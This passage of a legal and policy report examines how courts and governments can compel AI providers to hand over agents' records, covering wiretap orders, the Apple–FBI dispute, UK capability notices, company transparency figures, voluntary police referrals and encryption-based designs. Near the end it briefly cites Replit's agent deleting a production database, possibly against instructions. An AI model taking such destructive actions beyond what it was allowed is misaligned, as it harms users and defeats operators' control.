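The Wiretap Act also lets a judge order a company to help. In 2003 the federal appeals court for California and neighboring states considered the limits of this power. The case involved a system in luxury cars that connected drivers to roadside and emergency help. The company that installed it could also open a cellular connection to a car and hear conversations inside, and the FBI wanted to use this to listen to suspects in an organized crime investigation.

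In *The Company v. United States of America* (2003), Judges Berzon and Tallman agreed that the Act let a court order the company to assist, even though it wasn't a phone company, but they disagreed about whether this order met the Act's condition that assistance cause "a minimum of interference" with the customer's service. While the FBI was listening, the customer couldn't use the rest of the system. The emergency button would only have sounded a tone on the open line, and Berzon's majority opinion said the FBI "is not in the business of providing emergency road services" (quoted in The Register, 2003). The court therefore ruled for the company, 2–1. Tallman, in *United States for an Order Authorizing the Roving Interception of Oral Communications*, thought the FBI could have carried out the order lawfully.

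The reasoning would do little to protect Dana, because her provider already stores each step her agent takes and can copy it as the agent works, without slowing the agent down, removing any feature or alerting her. Stanford CIS's *Auto communications systems permit secret eavesdropping* (2003) describes news coverage at the time pointing out that the ruling left police free to eavesdrop through cars if the service kept working. The part of the ruling on which the judges agreed is probably more important for agents, because it makes it hard for an AI company to argue that the Act's duty to assist applies only to phone companies.

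A provider could still rely on the ruling if monitoring would break something it had promised. For example, if it could read an agent's memory only by turning off encryption the user had paid for, it could argue that the order took away a service. That argument might fail, because the interference would be smaller than in the car case, where the customer lost the whole service.

### Apple, the FBI and software that didn't exist

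In December 2015 two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered one attacker's locked work iPhone, but couldn't safely guess the passcode because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. In February 2016 Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to write software that would remove this limit and the delays between guesses.

Her authority was the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to carry out their other powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court had used it to make a phone company help the FBI record dialed numbers. The Court considered whether the company was too far removed from the case, whether the burden was unreasonable, and whether the FBI needed the help.

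Apple argued that the comparison failed because the phone company already used such recording devices and only had to lend a line and some expertise, while Apple would have to create a product it considered dangerous. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The government answered that this was a small burden for a very large company, that the software could be tied to one phone, and that Apple had caused the difficulty by designing the lock.

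The courts didn't settle these arguments. Two weeks after Pym's order, magistrate judge James Orenstein in Brooklyn refused a similar request in a drug case. He reasoned that Congress had considered how far technology companies must help the police and had chosen not to impose this duty. A 1994 law requires phone carriers to build wiretapping capability into their networks, but it exempts "information services". In March the government dropped the San Bernardino case because an outside party had unlocked the phone, and it later dropped the Brooklyn case after someone supplied the passcode. No appeals court ruled on either case.

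Orenstein's reasoning is stronger, since it would be odd if a general statute from 1789 gave judges a power that Congress withheld in a detailed one. AI companies also benefit from it, because their agents look much more like information services than phone lines. But the reasoning protects a provider only from having to build something new. If the provider can already export Dana's records, a warrant requires it to do so.

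Dana's agent is signed in to her bank, so investigators might make a request that didn't arise in the iPhone case, asking the provider to have the agent fetch next month's statement or casually ask her about the client list. Neither would require much engineering, so Apple's argument about burden would be weak. The better objection is that the provider would go beyond handing over evidence and use Dana's own agent to search another company's system or to question her, which a warrant for stored records doesn't authorize.

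In 2013 the FBI wanted to monitor one customer of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service, and a court ordered the owner to hand over keys that protected all its customers. He closed the company. An appeals court upheld a contempt ruling against him in 2014, but only because he had failed to raise his main objections in time. An AI company that holds a master key to its customers' agents should therefore expect a demand for it.

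### Britain's notice to Apple

British law explicitly gives the government a power that the FBI had to improvise. Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to be able to assist with future warrants and data requests. The minister must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner (a serving or retired senior judge) must approve it. The notice can require the operator to remove "electronic protection" it has applied, which in practice means encryption. The government can also give a notice to a company abroad.

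A notice makes sure that the company can comply when police or intelligence agencies request data, but they still need a warrant or other authorization for each request.

Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the minister to consult the company before issuing a notice and to weigh the cost, the technical feasibility and the number of users affected. The company must obey the notice and may not reveal that it exists without permission. A notice lapses after two years unless the government renews it or adds requirements.

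In January 2025 the government gave Apple such a notice, demanding the ability to read encrypted iCloud backups worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to most of a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read the data. Apple withdrew the setting in the UK in February and later went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

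American officials objected on behalf of US citizens. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. That order is believed to apply only to the UK, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), a report on the community news site anoni.net. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

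Throughout, the government would neither confirm nor deny that any notice existed. *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) quotes a letter in which two members of the US Congress wrote that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and the attorney general but not Congress.

On November 19, 2026, the same three judges ruled that the government hadn't shown that confirming the notice would damage national security, and confirmed it themselves. They inferred that the government had authorized briefings to the press and noted that it had let Apple speak to US officials. *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026) summarizes the ruling as finding that anyone with a passing interest in the subject already knew about the notice. The contents of the notice remain secret, and the tribunal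 hasn't decided whether it is lawful. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. On November 21, people in the UK still couldn't turn on Advanced Data Protection. Apple says existing users will have to turn it off, but it had set no deadline by then.

*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports a government spokesperson's argument that judges can authorize access to a criminal's home or parcels and that "the online world is no different". On this account, the notice only makes Apple maintain an ability it has always had. That fairly describes ordinary iCloud backups, whose keys Apple holds, but not accounts using Advanced Data Protection, where Apple would have to regain access it had deliberately given up. The comparison with a house is also incomplete, because a search warrant applies to one suspect, whereas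 the notice has taken the option of stronger encryption away from everyone in the UK. The government's best argument is that a judge's warrant is worthless if nobody but the user can unlock the data, and British law does leave the choice between access and stronger protection to ministers and judges. The tribunal still has to decide whether the Act lets them control the security features a company offers.

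### A British notice to an agent's provider

Dana and Maria's provider could probably receive a notice if it offers its agent in Britain. The government's *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025) applies the definition of a telecommunications operator to cloud-based services, including those that help people create, manage or store communications. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* defines communication to include signals "between a person and a thing or between things", so the American doubt about an agent's automated steps hardly arises in Britain.

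Providers of most agents now on sale can already read the records, so the government wouldn't need a notice to make them readable. It might want one to make a provider build a reliable way to deliver an agent's activity live. British law treats communications stored in a system as capable of interception, so a single interception warrant could cover both old conversations and each new step the agent takes.

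A notice would matter more for an agent whose memory only the user can unlock. The provider might have to keep a key or, like Apple, stop offering that design in Britain. The government can require an operator to tell it in advance about certain changes to its service, so it could learn of such a design before launch. A notice limited to the UK would not affect Maria, in Lyon, but a worldwide one, like the first Apple received, could.

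### Rules that would make companies keep telemetry

Britain can also order operators to keep data they would otherwise delete. The code of practice limits these retention notices to communications data, such as IP addresses, times and the location of a device. Operators don't have to keep anything until they receive a notice. For an agent, a notice would cover telemetry and perhaps a list of the services it contacted, but not conversations.

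The European Commission has been assessing whether to replace differing national laws on keeping metadata with EU rules. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026), reports that the Commission had planned a possible proposal for mid-2026. In July, EPRS still described one as expected soon and said member states, industry and civil society were divided over its scope. An internal EU document from November 2025 discussed covering cloud services, messaging apps and VPNs, according to TechNadu's *EU Prepares Wider Data Retention Rules, VPN Providers Could Be Affected*.

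None of these accounts mentions AI. But an agent that stores a customer's files is hard to distinguish from a cloud service, so a law with that scope would probably cover it unless the drafters made an exception. The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly struck down blanket retention of traffic and location data for fighting ordinary crime, but it has allowed broader retention of IP addresses. A new law would therefore have to limit retention more tightly for a list of every service Maria's agent contacted than for her IP address.

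### Dana and Maria under these orders

| Question | Civil preservation order | US wiretap order | UK technical capability notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may demand it? | A party to a lawsuit, through the court | Federal prosecutors, and state ones where state law allows | A government minister |
| Who approves, and on what standard? | A judge, to protect relevant evidence | A judge, on probable cause and proof that other methods won't do | A judicial commissioner, who reviews whether it is necessary and proportionate |
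| Which agent records does it reach? | The logs it names, which the provider keeps but doesn't yet hand over | Conversations and most steps, as they happen | None by itself; it makes records available to later warrants |
| Whose data does it cover, and where? | Possibly every user's; the 2025 settlement released European data | The account it names, with both sides of the correspondence; less certain if the servers are abroad | Possibly any user's, though the current notice to Apple reportedly covers only the UK |
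| Does anyone tell the user, and who can object? | The provider may tell users and can object | The target learns afterwards; the provider can object | The provider may not tell anyone, but can go to the tribunal |

The Wiretap Act protects Maria better than the other American laws do. If the FBI tapped Dana's agent and collected the letter about the clinic as it arrived, the judge could have Maria notified too. The Act also lets anyone who took part in an intercepted conversation challenge the tap, even if the account wasn't theirs.

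## How AI companies answer demands, and how design limits what they can hand over

Almost every order in the preceding sections goes to a company rather than the user. Some companies publish how many demands they receive and how they respond, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic distinguishes an agent's records from ordinary chats. Their latest figures also end before OpenAI launched dots in September 2026.

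### The published figures

OpenAI and Anthropic both sort demands into non-content requests (such as subpoenas for account details), content requests (such as warrants for conversations), and emergency requests (which come without legal process).

The table combines OpenAI's reports for the second halves of 2024 and 2025, the headline figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, and Anthropic's fourth report. The headline figures include only the number of requests. OpenAI counts the accounts whose data it disclosed, while Anthropic counts the accounts that the requests concerned.

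| Company and period | Type | Requests | Led to disclosure | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | Non-content | 57 | 43 (75%) | 114 |
| | Content | 13 | 10 (77%) | 17 |
| | Emergency | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | Non-content | 224 | 146 (65%) | 307 |
| | Content | 75 | 62 (83%) | 84 |
| | Emergency | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Non-content | 620 | – | – |
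| | Content | 146 | – | – |
| | Emergency | 28 | – | – |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | Non-content | 20 | 7 (35%) | 55 |
| | Content | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| | Emergency | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic also received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts. The report containing these figures was still its newest on government requests when Anthropic last updated its transparency page, in July 2026.

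OpenAI's total rose from 71 requests to 794 in 18 months. That is still small, at roughly one request per 1.1 million weekly users over half a year, based on the more than 900 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Google's *Global requests for user information* shows 236,520 requests in the first half of 2024, about 300 times as many, and Google disclosed some information in 82% of cases. Google received 12,539 requests even in the second half of 2009, when it began counting. Meta received 374,516 in the first half of 2025, according to the chart site Voronoi, which cites Meta's own report.

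Those company-wide totals don't show how often police ask for AI conversations. A warrant for everything in a Google account could bring in chats with Gemini, Google's AI model, without anyone counting it as a demand for AI data.

The disclosure rates don't reliably show how hard a company resists. OpenAI gave data in response to one of ten emergency requests in late 2025, but its report doesn't specify whether it refused the other nine or had no data to give. Request counts also don't measure how much each request reveals. A warrant for one ChatGPT conversation and a warrant for a year of records from Dana's agent, including screenshots of her bank account, each count as one content request.

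### What the ranges for secret demands hide

The table leaves out national security letters and orders under FISA because US law lets companies report those only in ranges. OpenAI's range for the second half of 2025 is 0–249 demands, affecting 0–249 accounts. A company can use narrower ranges if it accepts a longer delay. Anthropic reports in steps of 100, once a year and a year late. Its latest figure, for 2024, is 0–99, the same as for 2023.

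The range "0–249" doesn't show whether OpenAI received no secret demands or more than three times as many as it received content requests. It also doesn't show how much information each demand obtained. A letter that gets Dana's name and a Section 702 directive that gets all of Maria's conversations would each add one account to the total.

Section 702 had almost 350,000 targets in 2025, but secret demands affected at most 249 OpenAI accounts in the second half of that year. Intelligence agencies were therefore collecting from ChatGPT on a far smaller scale than the program as a whole. That could change as more people give an agent access to their mail.

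### What the companies promise

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI, as xAI now calls itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insists on a warrant for content? | Yes, or an equivalent | Requires "valid legal process", such as a subpoena or warrant | Yes, in US criminal cases | Requires "appropriate legal process", such as a subpoena, court order or warrant |
| Tells the user? | Before disclosure, unless the law forbids it | Yes, unless it believes the law forbids it | By email before disclosure, unless the law forbids it | Makes no promise in its police guidelines |
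| Broad or vague demands | Police must identify the account, the period and the kinds of record | May reject them | Tries to narrow them and sometimes refuses | Will not process them |
| Emergencies | May disclose to prevent death or serious injury | May disclose if harm is imminent | May disclose to prevent death or serious harm | Not covered in its police guidelines |

These are the rules published by OpenAI (2026), Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI. All but SpaceXSI make exceptions to notifying users, chiefly for emergencies.

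EFF credits OpenAI with explicitly acknowledging the warrant requirement and thinks Anthropic could be more precise. The difference probably matters little now, because if the Stored Communications Act covers Anthropic, the company can't lawfully give police Dana's conversations in response to a subpoena. A clear public promise would matter much more if courts decided that the Act doesn't cover AI companies, since a company that had made one would find it harder to quietly comply with a subpoena.

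The promise to notify users is probably the most useful one to Dana. The users who fought Homeland Security's subpoenas in court could do so only because they knew about them. If the Ohio detective gets a warrant without a gag order, a company with OpenAI's policy would tell Dana before it handed over any data. OpenAI may also tell users about a preservation request "when circumstances warrant", so she might hear even earlier.

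Notice doesn't always go to the person whose records police want. When an organization manages the account, Google notifies the administrator, and Anthropic generally asks investigators to approach a business customer first. If Dana used her employer's agent, her employer could learn of the demand before she did, which is a problem when the employer is accusing her.

These promises protect Maria less. OpenAI tells police outside Ireland to send demands for European users' data through treaties and other government channels, though it may make exceptions. That policy took effect in January 2026, before prosecutors could use European Production Orders. A prosecutor in Lyon can now use one to bypass those channels, and the company may not tell Maria.

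EFF asks AI companies to fight bulk orders in court, give users advance notice, and publish how many demands they receive, with bulk orders counted separately. OpenAI and Google promise advance notice. OpenAI and Anthropic publish totals but no separate count of bulk orders. None of the four policies includes a commitment to go to court against a reverse search, although OpenAI's rule that a demand must "unambiguously identify" the accounts would give it a reason to refuse one. The Maine warrant met that test with a prompt about Sherlock Holmes, but a request for everyone who had asked how to leave an accounting firm would fail it.

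### Reports to the police that nobody demanded

A company can also go to the police first. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act allows this, and the Fourth Amendment generally doesn't restrict a private company acting on its own initiative. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process:

1. Automated tools, including classifiers and reasoning models, scan what users write and how they behave.
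2. Trained staff read flagged conversations in context, including patterns over time.
3. Cases that suggest serious harm go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people.

In June 2025, human reviewers at OpenAI examined an account belonging to an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. On February 10, 2026, its owner killed eight people, six of them at a school. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that reviewers had not seen the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required before contacting police. OpenAI had since relaxed its criteria, so a user no longer had to mention a target, a method or a time, and O'Leary wrote that the company would now report the same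 account. OpenAI also found that the killer had opened a second account after the ban.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized in April for the company's failure to report a mass shooter in Canada. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). In September the province and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman. They rely on a duty to warn the police, which no court has ever applied to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

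OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It received 146 content requests in the entire previous half-year, so police may now learn about more of its users from the company than from warrants. The table of government requests doesn't include these reports because it counts only what governments ask for.

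OpenAI didn't publish how many of the 200 led to an arrest, or how many concerned people who turned out to be harmless. It linked to news of a case in Brazil as an example of a disrupted plot. OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and then went home with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching the boy. He denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The complaint is fair whether or not the charge is true, because a reader needs the replies to judge whether the user or the model steered the conversation toward violence.

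In the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, the European legal scholar Christakis (2026) criticizes how little the public knows about the criteria for reporting users, the number of reports and the error rate. OpenAI has since published one of those numbers and promises a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to breaking down reports by country. An error rate matters more, because companies are now mostly under pressure to report. A company that fails to report a killer faces lawsuits and pressure from ministers, while one that reports an angry but harmless person rarely hears about it again.

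An agent's memory makes such mistakes more likely. Dana once told her agent that she couldn't stand her manager. If the agent saved this as a lasting fact and repeated it in later tasks, a reviewer looking for patterns over time could mistake the repetition for a fixation.

Reports of child sexual abuse material are far more common. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the national clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic sent 15,079. These reports create records that police can ask for later. xAI wrote in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that it keeps the data on users it reports for 12 months.

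### Designs that leave less to hand over

A provider can hand over only the data it has. Christakis argues that the features that make an assistant useful, such as memory, logging and connected tools, also make its records easy to preserve, search and disclose. Four kinds of design are meant to keep an assistant useful while limiting what can be disclosed, but each is harder to apply to an agent than to a chatbot.

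A company that deletes conversations after a day has little to hand over to police or anyone else. In December 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the opposing side in a copyright case, and those could not include conversations that were never stored. But an agent needs some record of what it did earlier in the week. If the provider deletes the conversation and keeps only the agent's memory entry, it keeps the less reliable record. A preservation request or court order can also arrive before the data is deleted.

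**Processing on the user's own device.** If the model runs on Dana's laptop, the provider may hold only account details and some telemetry. Google similarly moved Location History to users' phones. But the strongest models need much more computing power than a laptop has, so many agents that run at home still send text to a hosted model, whose developer may log it. The agent also stops working when Dana closes the lid. Police can seize the laptop, along with the agent's transcripts and login tokens, but Dana still benefits because they usually can't take it without her noticing.

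A provider can encrypt an agent's memory and logs so that only the user's devices can unlock them, as Apple's Advanced Data Protection does for iCloud backups. A backup can stay locked for years, but an agent has to read its memory to use it. When the agent looks up which days suit one of the user's contacts, the provider's computer must hold the unlocked text at least briefly, and someone with a wiretap order could try to collect it then. An agent that works while the user sleeps needs the key without the user present, which removes much of the protection. The design works best for old records, such as last year's finished tasks.

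**Confidential computing** is meant to let a company's computers process data that the company can't see. The processor seals off the program's memory so that staff who operate the machine can't read it. The hardware certifies exactly which software it is running, and the user's phone checks this before sending an encrypted request that only that software can open. In the strictest versions, the software discards the conversation once it has answered.

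Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too large for an iPhone, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp both work broadly like this. Christakis, who had proposed a similar "Sealed Mode" for the most sensitive chats, cites them as proof that such protection is feasible for millions of consumers. On May 13, 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which lets people talk to Meta AI in WhatsApp without Meta being able to read the conversation. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* calls it the most significant structural change in consumer chatbot privacy in two years. That article builds on Christakis' study, so it isn't an independent assessment of his idea.

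Meta's agent, Muse, runs in a separate virtual machine, which protects it from intruders and other software. But a company that operates an ordinary virtual machine can normally still read its contents.

Suppose Dana's provider sealed its agent as tightly as Incognito Chat. When she rebooks her flight, the records would look like this:

| Record | Could the provider hand over a readable copy? | Who else has it? |
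|---|---|---|
| Her request and the agent's reply | No | Her phone, if she keeps the chat |
| Maria's letter | No | Dana's mail company |
| The flight search and the purchase | No | The airline and her bank |
| Memory entry about Maria's clinic | No, if only Dana's devices can unlock it | Dana's devices |
| Account name, payment details and session times | Yes | Her bank has the payments |

Memory is the difficult case. A personal agent has to remember things between tasks, so the provider of a sealed system would have to store the memory encrypted and let only the sealed software open it. Whoever controls the release of the key then controls the records. The company also writes the software, and a government could order it to write a version that leaks. Apple's design makes this harder to do secretly, because users' devices accept only software that Apple has published for inspection, but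 the protection depends on somebody inspecting it. Researchers have also broken into sealed processors when they had physical access to the machine. Participants in the discussion that Abdalla describes made the general point that encryption and private processing protect users only as well as companies implement them.

Investigators would have to look elsewhere. The Ohio detective could still get the airline's and the bank's records with a subpoena, and the emails with a warrant. The resignation letter and the message about Dana's manager would exist only on her own devices.

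### Safety work needs the same records

A provider can't notice a planned shooting in conversations it can't read. If ChatGPT had been designed so that OpenAI couldn't read users' conversations, the company could not have reviewed those in the account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Christakis regards this as the old argument about encryption in a new setting, because an AI provider also supplies one side of the conversation.

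One way to monitor a sealed system is to run the classifier inside it and let only an alert out. The model could also refuse to help or direct the user to a crisis line without telling anyone. An alert without the conversation would leave nothing for OpenAI's reviewers to check, and they are supposed to catch the classifier's mistakes. If the alert included the conversation, the system would no longer be sealed for anyone the classifier flagged, rightly or wrongly. A company could reasonably seal some uses and monitor others, provided that users can tell which uses are monitored.

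Agents give companies a second reason to keep records, which is to investigate failures. When Replit's agent deleted a production database, the founder needed to know whether the model had ignored an instruction, and could find out only from the conversation and the action log. A company that discards its logs also can't measure how often this happens. Abdalla reports that participants saw tradeoffs between keeping data for accuracy, personalization and safety and keeping less for privacy.

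The GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Providers must keep any of these logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A prosecutor with a production order could find these logs very useful.

These logging duties probably don't cover Maria's agent. The high-risk list concerns uses such as screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. It would include a recruiter's agent that ranked Dana's job applications, but not an agent that books trains for a private person. The Act as passed set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the uses on that list, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2, 2027. The duties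 on developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025, are more relevant to a company like OpenAI. The developers of the most powerful models must document and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't require them to store every user's conversations. A provider that keeps all of Maria's screenshots for months is therefore not doing so because of the AI Act.

The obvious compromise is a log that records only which tools the agent used and when. It would satisfy many auditors, but this kind of record made Dana look like a spy to the FBI because it left out what she had asked for.

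It might be better to keep the full log encrypted, with the key on Dana's devices, and let the provider hold only a digital fingerprint that proves nobody has altered the log. Dana could unlock the log for the provider after a failure, or for the detective to show what she had asked for. She could also refuse, and American courts disagree about when a judge can make a suspect unlock a device, so the detective might have to build the case with records from the airline, the bank and the mail company.
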